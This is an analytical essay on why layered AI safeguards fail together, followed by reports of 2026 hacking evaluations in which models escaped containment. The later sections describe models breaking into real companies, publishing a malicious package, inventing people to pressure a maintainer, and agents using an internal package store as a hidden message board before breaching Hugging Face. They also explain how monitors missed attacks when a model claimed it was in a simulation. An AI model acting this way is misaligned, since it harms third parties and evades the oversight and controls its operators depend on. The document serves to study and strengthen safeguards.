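Claude tried to read those secrets, assuming that the access controls would stop it if necessary. People who combine safeguards often reason the same way, and they usually justify it by multiplying the safeguards' miss rates. Suppose a model fails to decline 5% of harmful requests and a tool-call reviewer fails to block 5% of harmful actions. If these failures are unrelated, both safeguards miss 5% of 5%, or one harmful request in 400 (0.25%). More generally, if two safeguards miss shares a and b of the harmful cases and their failures are unrelated, both miss a share ab.

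But the reviewer's 5% is an average over its whole test set, and in use the reviewer matters only for requests that the model has failed to decline. If it misses a third of those, the pair misses a third of the model's 5%, or about 1.7%. Both teams' scores are still accurate, but calculating the pair's miss rate requires the reviewer's miss rate on requests the model missed, which neither team can find by testing its own safeguard alone.

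Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap:

joint miss rate = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

Here r is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is zero if a miss by one safeguard gives no information about the other, and it rises as they miss more of the same cases. The product ab is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation. With a and b both at 5% and r at 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.25% plus 1.43%, or about 1.7%, which is nearly seven times the rate under independence.

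Correlation matters most when the safeguards are good. If both teams halved their miss rates to 2.5%, the joint miss rate would fall to a quarter of its previous level if the safeguards were independent, but only by about half, to 0.8%, if r stayed at 0.3.

The joint rate can never exceed the smaller of a and b. Adding a safeguard, even one that duplicates another, can therefore let more harm through only if it makes another safeguard worse.

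### Why unrelated safeguards miss the same cases

Two safeguards can fail together without sharing any code, data or staff, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests look like ordinary office work, as the departing administrator's export does. The model and the reviewer each miss 41% of these and 1% of the rest, so each misses 5% overall. Suppose also that their misses are unrelated within each group. The pair still misses 1.69% of all harmful requests, almost exactly the figure for r = 0.3, and nearly all of those look like office work.

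A single event can also disable several safeguards. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. The breakup and the fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023).

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) takes the reasoning about hard cases that Eckhardt and Lee first worked out for software and applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test code. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, calls for a checker that is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet this standard while licensing the same model, and so have the same blind spots. The objection applies equally to two teams in one company. Codex's reviewer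 is a Codex agent, and putting it under a different manager would not give it different training. Ghanem hypothesises more broadly that AI systems from one source fail together at writing, defending and testing code, but notes that nobody has yet measured this directly.

Ghanem proposes testing for independence by dividing the checker's miss rate on the developer's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Published figures for Codex allow a rough estimate. Codex's reviewer cut the success rate of prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, so it missed about 31% of the attacks that beat the model. On OpenAI's own synthetic injections, it missed 9.8%. The ratio is about 3, and multiplying the separate rates would have predicted a success rate of only 1.9%. But the tests used different attacks and perhaps different versions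 of the reviewer, so correlation may explain only part of the gap.

### Programs written separately that failed together

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method assumes that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

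The researchers asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million more and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

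Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so we would expect if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed on all 323 of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure. The Californian program was useless as a backup for the Virginian one, although it had given the right answer in 99.9% of its tests.

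The correlation between those two programs is only about 0.59, because the Californian program also failed on 613 inputs that the other handled correctly. A backup can therefore catch nothing even when r is well below 1.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Many were subtle errors of geometry. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. However, programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same input. Four programmers wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but this made programs fail together only eight times.

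The experiment covered one small program, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. More experience may not have helped much, since the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several of the shared faults. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce such faults.

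Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs got the same two conditions wrong, both about fitting three points inside a circle. Many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, even where a smaller one would contain them. Switching to another agent or language did not eliminate the shared failures.

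Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of the original average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times by itself and which any two better programs could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program but not those that programs shared.

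### Language models that make the same mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for language models by asking 15 open-weight models to judge true and false statements. Across pairs of models, r averaged 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28 for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The 0.3 in the worked example is therefore realistic for factual statements, but the correlation may differ when models judge whether an action is harmful.

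Pairing models from different families helped only a little. With one kind of probe, it lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would have gained far more from choosing an accurate reviewer than from choosing one from a different family. Because these models each made many mistakes, correlation accounted for only about half of the overlap in their errors. For two safeguards that each miss 5%, an r of 0.3 would account for 85% of the overlap, and making them independent would help much more.

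More accurate models may also be less independent in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models. Capable models may make most of their remaining mistakes on the hardest questions. If so, upgrading the agent and its reviewer would lower both miss rates but raise r.

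In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The last figure is a closer match for safeguards, because any one of them can usually block an action on its own. However, 15 reviewers with a veto each would also block a lot of legitimate work.

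Shared misses are hard to find in a company's own records because neither safeguard raises an alarm. Gorbett and colleagues tried to detect them by giving models opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error, and researchers can detect it without an answer key. But if both accept only the false statement, they look the same as two models that agree on the truth. Two safeguards that consistently treated the clinic's export as authorised would leave the same kind of record as two that were right.

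### Training techniques with the same weaknesses

Safeguards' failures can also become correlated when developers train a model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) assesses seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. It begins by comparing two extremes. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed on the same cases.

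Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements all take few resources to adopt, and they shared almost all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai argue that each could fail if AI capabilities advance too far or too abruptly, if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways. The pair with the fewest shared weaknesses was debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's activations. Dangerous generalisation was the only condition that clearly threatened both.

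Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table shows whether a technique could fail in some condition but gives no probabilities, so it cannot provide a value for r. It also covers only methods that make the model itself safer, not monitoring and similar controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from those methods.

A sandbox is a good example, because it gives an innocent-sounding request no more access than a suspicious one. Ghanem similarly argues that software checks with fixed rules can be independent of a language model's mistakes, but only for the faults they cover. The clinic's export gets past both safeguards for different reasons. It gets past the model because it sounds ordinary, and past the sandbox because the email tool is on the list. A sandbox will often catch what a model misses, but a developer still has to measure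 how often.

### Whether a backup makes people careless

So far, the miss rates a and b have stayed fixed. But a team may become less careful when it knows that another team is also checking, and a backup can then do harm.

The classic defence of duplication is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) by the political scientist Martin Landau. Landau opened with a flight that had a rudder problem, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane. He credited the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy and thought organisations needed it too, although many administrators regarded overlap between government agencies as waste. He warned that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).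 This is a good reason for an AI company to have more than one team look at the same risk.

But people, unlike aircraft parts, may work differently when they have a backup. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) pointed out that earlier work had treated agencies' behaviour as given, and built a model in which agencies choose how much effort to make.

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argued against simply adding backups. The United States was rushing to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons. An extra component can bring in a fault that disables the whole system, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers. Guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues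 to act, a pattern that Sagan called social shirking and psychologists have documented among bystanders. Finally, people who feel better protected may take more risks. In an AI company, that might mean giving an agent wider permissions because a reviewer now checks its actions.

Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cited NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, yet it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but a single crash can't show whether fewer would have done better.

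Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's numbers depend on the assumed effect of each added guard on the others. Sagan's example starts with a single guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards together would be 84% effective, and six would be useless. Bunn instead assumed each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, it climbs to nearly 100%. No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn suggested collecting some from mock attacks.

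### A model of two teams that rely on each other

A simple model shows how reliance could cancel the benefit of a second team. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Two teams each run a safeguard, and the company loses L if both safeguards miss. Each team cares about a share s of that loss. It can lower its own miss rate, m, at a cost of k·ln(1/m), which means that every halving of the miss rate costs the same. It also believes that the other team's safeguard misses a share b of the cases. It therefore chooses m to minimise its expected loss plus its cost:

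sLbm + k·ln(1/m)

The minimum comes where the value of catching slightly more equals the cost of doing so:

m = k/(sLb)

A team accepts a higher miss rate for itself when it expects a lower one from the other team. If k/L is 0.001, s is 1/2 and b is 1%, each team misses 20%. Even if their misses are independent, the pair misses 4%, which is 40 times the best joint miss rate for the company as a whole (k/L, or 0.1%). If the misses had a correlation of 0.3, the pair would miss 8.8%.

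| What each team believes the other misses | What each team then misses | What the pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no other safeguard) | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.04% |
| About 4.5% | About 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 100% |

At 4.5%, both teams' beliefs are correct. The pair then misses 0.2%, twice the company's optimum, because each team cares about only half the loss. The mistaken belief causes the rest of the increase, from 0.2% to 4%. One team that knew it was working alone would also miss 0.2%, so two teams that overestimate each other miss 20 times as much as one team without a backup. Teams that underestimate each other let almost nothing through, but they spend more than the avoided loss is worth.

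It can be reasonable for one team to rely on another. If one team really did miss only 1%, the other could miss 20% and the pair would miss 0.2%. The pair misses 4% because each team thinks it is the backup.

The result also depends on the cost formula. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) analyses a more general version in which everyone correctly predicts how careful the others will be. Each member still takes less care as the group grows. Extra members make the system safer only if the cost of care rises steeply enough that cutting the miss rate by 1% makes further cuts more than 1% more costly. The logarithmic cost lies exactly on that boundary, so one team and two well-informed teams both miss 0.2%. With a steeper cost of k(1/m − 1), one team would miss 4.5% and two would jointly miss 1.6%. With a cost less steep than the logarithm, two teams would do worse than one even with correct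 beliefs.

### When a second team does help

Correcting the mistaken beliefs would remove most of the damage in this model, but the teams could overreact. If both learned that the other missed 20%, each would cut its own miss rate to 1%. If they then learned about that improvement, both would relax to 20% again. Giving each team a fixed target to meet, whatever the other did, would stop the cycle. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish miss rates for their reviewers, so their teams may already work to such targets. If they do, reliance would be a smaller problem than in the model. The public accounts of Claude Code and Codex don't show whether any team has relaxed because of another's safeguard.

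Targets do little to reduce correlation, though, because a team can meet one by improving on easy cases. In the example with office-like requests, suppose both teams eliminated every miss on the other 90% of requests. Each team's miss rate would fall from 5% to 4.1%, but the joint miss rate would barely change, from 1.69% to 1.68%. If instead only the reviewer's team improved, by halving its misses on the office-like requests, the joint rate would fall to 0.85%. A second team is therefore most useful when it works on the cases that the other team misses. It may need different information for this, such as the clinic's staff list.

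A company can check whether the two safeguards miss the same requests by running the reviewer on the model's misses. Suppose the model fails to decline 50 of 1,000 harmful test requests, and the reviewer also has a 5% miss rate. The reviewer would miss two or three of those 50 if its misses were independent of the model's, and about 17 if the correlation were 0.3. Fifty cases are enough to tell these apart. The check becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. If a model missed one harmful request in a million, a company would need 50 million test requests to collect the same 50 misses.

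## Safeguards removed for tests that were thought to be sealed

These calculations all assume that both safeguards are on. Companies sometimes turn one off deliberately, which leaves the system only as safe as whatever remains. They do this routinely when they test how well a model can hack.

The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge. Evaluators hide a piece of secret data, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A classifier that blocks hacking would end the test almost at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports running transcripts of three such challenges through the cyber classifiers of three released models. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. With classifiers on, the test would mostly measure the classifiers.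 Evaluators want to know what the model could do for someone who got past the classifiers, because this helps a company decide which safeguards the model needs before release.

So the classifiers stay off, and safety depends on keeping the test sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the practice as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It reports three incidents in which containment had failed.

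### Four intrusions from Irregular's test environment

The evaluations came from Irregular, a security company that builds simulated networks and tests models in them for several leading developers. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of what Anthropic called "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Neither company has explained who had agreed to what. But Anthropic was describing an environment that Irregular had built, and apparently nobody checked whether the description was true.

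The mistake came to light only in late July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models, also running under reduced safeguards, had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, it found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. In four of the six, Claude had attacked the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The two organisations it had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

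In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions on the simulated target without finding the flag. It then came across the real company's website, broke in, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. In its written reasoning, it described the site and its users as real.

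Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and took more than a thousand actions to get it onto PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked credentials that Claude used to enter the firm's database.

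The third incident involved an unreleased research model. Partway through the model's run, the target machine reached its 24-hour limit and the environment automatically shut it down. While looking for the target, the model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally knocked its own target off the network and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work because of another configuration error. The model tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then scanned about 481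 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

### A British test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. As usual, it had asked the developers to turn off their classifiers. It had also given the models internet access, because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have access too.

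In ten of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

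Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about a fifth. That is far higher than the one in 23,500 from the larger search, but that search covered many models and tasks, including runs where the model may never have looked for a way out. Averaging over so many runs can make a behaviour look very rare even if it is common when a capable model has a nearly impossible task and a working connection.

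### Which safeguards were off, broken or missing

| Safeguard | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Off deliberately | Off deliberately |
| Containment | Broken: internet open by mistake | Internet open deliberately; the sandbox protecting AISI's other systems held |
| Scope stated in the prompt | Missing; the prompt also wrongly said there was no internet | Missing; some prompts also made the task look impossible within the rules |
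| Live monitoring of the run | Missing | Missing; general network monitoring raised the alarm later |
| The model's own judgement | Present and insufficient | Present and insufficient |

The Claude models in the three July incidents still had their ordinary safety training. But the evaluators had asked for an attack, so a general tendency to decline attacks did little. The models needed to work out whom they were allowed to attack, with little help from the prompts. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that, in the test with the name clash, the instructions included the target's internal addresses. Listing those addresses did not forbid the model to look elsewhere.

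Irregular argues that existing monitoring tools are a poor fit for hacking tests because they flag most of the attacks those tests are supposed to contain. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular's point about reading logs is fair, but in a sealed test, any traffic to the public internet is a much simpler warning sign. To use it, someone must first decide that the test is sealed. Irregular also runs evaluations with controlled internet access, so an outside connection was not necessarily a sign of trouble.

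The name clash affected other developers too. OpenAI said that one of its models exploited a real website for the same reason, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents on his blog (Willison, 2026). Meta also disclosed a breach during an Irregular evaluation. Three competitors with separate models and safety staff had related failures because they shared a supplier.

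Irregular maintains that the disclosures all refer to one underlying issue, which began in "a single evaluation scenario". This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports further objections from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey. Irregular attributed the name clash to human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the continual registration of new domains. Woodward noted that Irregular's proposed remedy, repeatedly rechecking names, would directly address only the last of these. He also complained that Irregular's post named no one responsible for the corrective measures. Irregular does plan to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which would address the misunderstanding.

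### Which safeguards would have caught the incidents

Anthropic later tested its other safeguards on the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Even when the classifiers were given only the model's actions, without the instructions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and a single flagged turn can end a session. This is reassuring for released products, but the classifiers would not have helped the evaluators, because many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing what the test required.

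The other results were mixed. The table shows how two systems performed on each incident: auto mode, which reviews tool calls in Claude Code, and an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor with the model's reasoning | Missed it; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught it; flagged about 50% | Caught it, after the model wrote about the harm |
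| Offline monitor without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | No figure published | Would probably have missed it |

Anthropic counts auto mode as successful in two of the three cases. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different approach and was blocked again. The research model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. Auto mode also asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row, but these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours with no human turns, so a user may not have been available to answer.

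The offline monitor missed Mythos 5's attack because it relied on the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated, and so judged the attack to be permitted. This result supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier. But removing the reasoning would probably have hidden the research model's intrusion, because its tool calls and their results did not make the harm obvious. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases but raise more false alarms. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either version.

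Anthropic also built a new live monitor after the incidents. If a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic found that it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but the test was not demanding, since Anthropic designed the monitor with them in mind. Its task is easier than that of the other monitors because it can detect an unexpected connection without deciding whether an attack is legitimate.

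### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) It reasoned that Claude had been misinformed. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a model that believes it has no internet access might reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

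By 31 August the company was describing a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. The September assessment called the two model problems biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

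The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model noted that publishing its package on the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Researchers later showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% of them as real.

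More accurate beliefs might not have stopped Mythos 5. The researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of reruns with the evidence, up from about 11% without it, but it kept acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns in both cases. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

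Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

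The research model's decision to stop gave little reason for optimism. When researchers reran the incident from the moment the model recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was. The model gave up much more reliably when its instructions allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, quitting every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

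To find out how common such behaviour is, Anthropic built a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose rates were 21% and 22%. All these rates probably overstate the risk in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they believed, correctly in this case, that something about the situation was fake.

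*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions about the AISI incident. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its human targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

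How much to trust the newer models is still disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising a test.

METR may be able to settle some of these questions. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, covers a different subject. It was based only on the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

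### Security failure or alignment failure

Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in sealed environments, and that is surely right. But they would have been far less serious if the models had stopped when they reached real companies. Since both things had to go wrong, it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. The label matters mainly because it affects who has to fix the problem. If the incidents are called an "operational failure", the fix falls to whoever handles environments, prompts and suppliers, whereas if they are called "misalignment", it falls to whoever trains the models.

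The balance also differs from case to case. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times and could not, so most of that failure seems operational, although the model never questioned whether it was authorised to enter the other systems. Mythos 5 at AISI is near the opposite extreme, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access to download tools and it still deceived real people. The mistake at Irregular therefore cannot fully explain how Mythos 5 behaved.

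A decision during training had also made containment more important. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on some deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. The public accounts do not show whether the people arranging hacking tests knew about this choice. Even if they did, the alignment scores would have given them little reason to add protection.

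AISI provides the clearest evidence that one safeguard relied on another. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people or misusing the internet because, with models that had alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". It left out a limit on actions because it expected the model to behave well. Anthropic had similarly switched off its classifiers at Irregular because it expected the test environment to stay sealed. Both expectations were reasonable for earlier models, but AISI admits it did not revisit its own quickly enough as models improved.

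Both organisations have since rejected this kind of reliance. AISI (2026) wrote in October that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic wrote in September that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. Together, these positions amount to a fixed target for each safeguard, which would prevent the mutual relaxation described in the previous section.

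None of this establishes that separate teams inside Anthropic caused the incidents. The documented misunderstanding was between two companies, and the public accounts do not name the Anthropic team that managed the work with Irregular. The one hint of an internal gap is Anthropic's statement that a company-wide security drive, which had been hardening its systems since April, missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A team protecting model weights and customer data may have seen tests outside the company's own systems as low risk, but this is an inference.

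### New rules for testing partners

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them under new practices, which it follows itself and asks every partner testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

By default, tests must now run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. Before testing begins, the partner should also confirm that the challenge has a solution and have the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access.

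Every prompt must state which targets, actions and networks the model may use. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims ("You do not have internet access"). In the incidents, a false claim gave Claude grounds for treating the real internet as fake, whereas an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to work.

It is less certain how much a written limit would help in a very long run. When researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. A rule present from the start might work better, because it could prevent the model from choosing a harmful plan, but these experiments did not test that.

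The partner must also run a live monitor that is given the scope of the exercise, reads the model's thinking, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that leaves the scope. Giving the monitor the scope should make it harder for a model to pass off a third party's server as a permitted target. But the Mythos 5 incident shows the danger of letting a monitor read the model's thinking, and the rules do not require a second check that leaves the thinking out.

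Checking beforehand that a challenge has a solution would not have helped with two of the four incidents, because the research model's target shut down partway through and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. Both models needed a working way to quit, which is not among the main requirements. AISI has adopted similar measures, including live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, and it now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

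## Early warnings that no one put together

Anthropic discovered its intrusions by searching old transcripts, but OpenAI's staff noticed trouble as it happened, at least three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time the work continued or soon resumed, and nobody seems to have connected the observations until after the break-in.

OpenAI published the fullest account on 26 August in two documents, the technical report mentioned earlier and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both warrant some caution about who knew what, because outside lawyers had helped with the response and, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier that week.

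### From the first note to the break-in

OpenAI runs much of its training and testing in sandboxes that should have no direct internet access. It let agents install software through Artifactory, an internal package store that could fetch new packages from the internet. On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board. This required no hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write files there. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

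Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team, describe its duties, or say whether the team told anyone.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and found that agents in the test were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator rights over the store the day before, though it is unclear whether the responders knew.

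Heavy activity by the agents crashed the store late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

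By early 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and that afternoon they started a new board in a different part of the store. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

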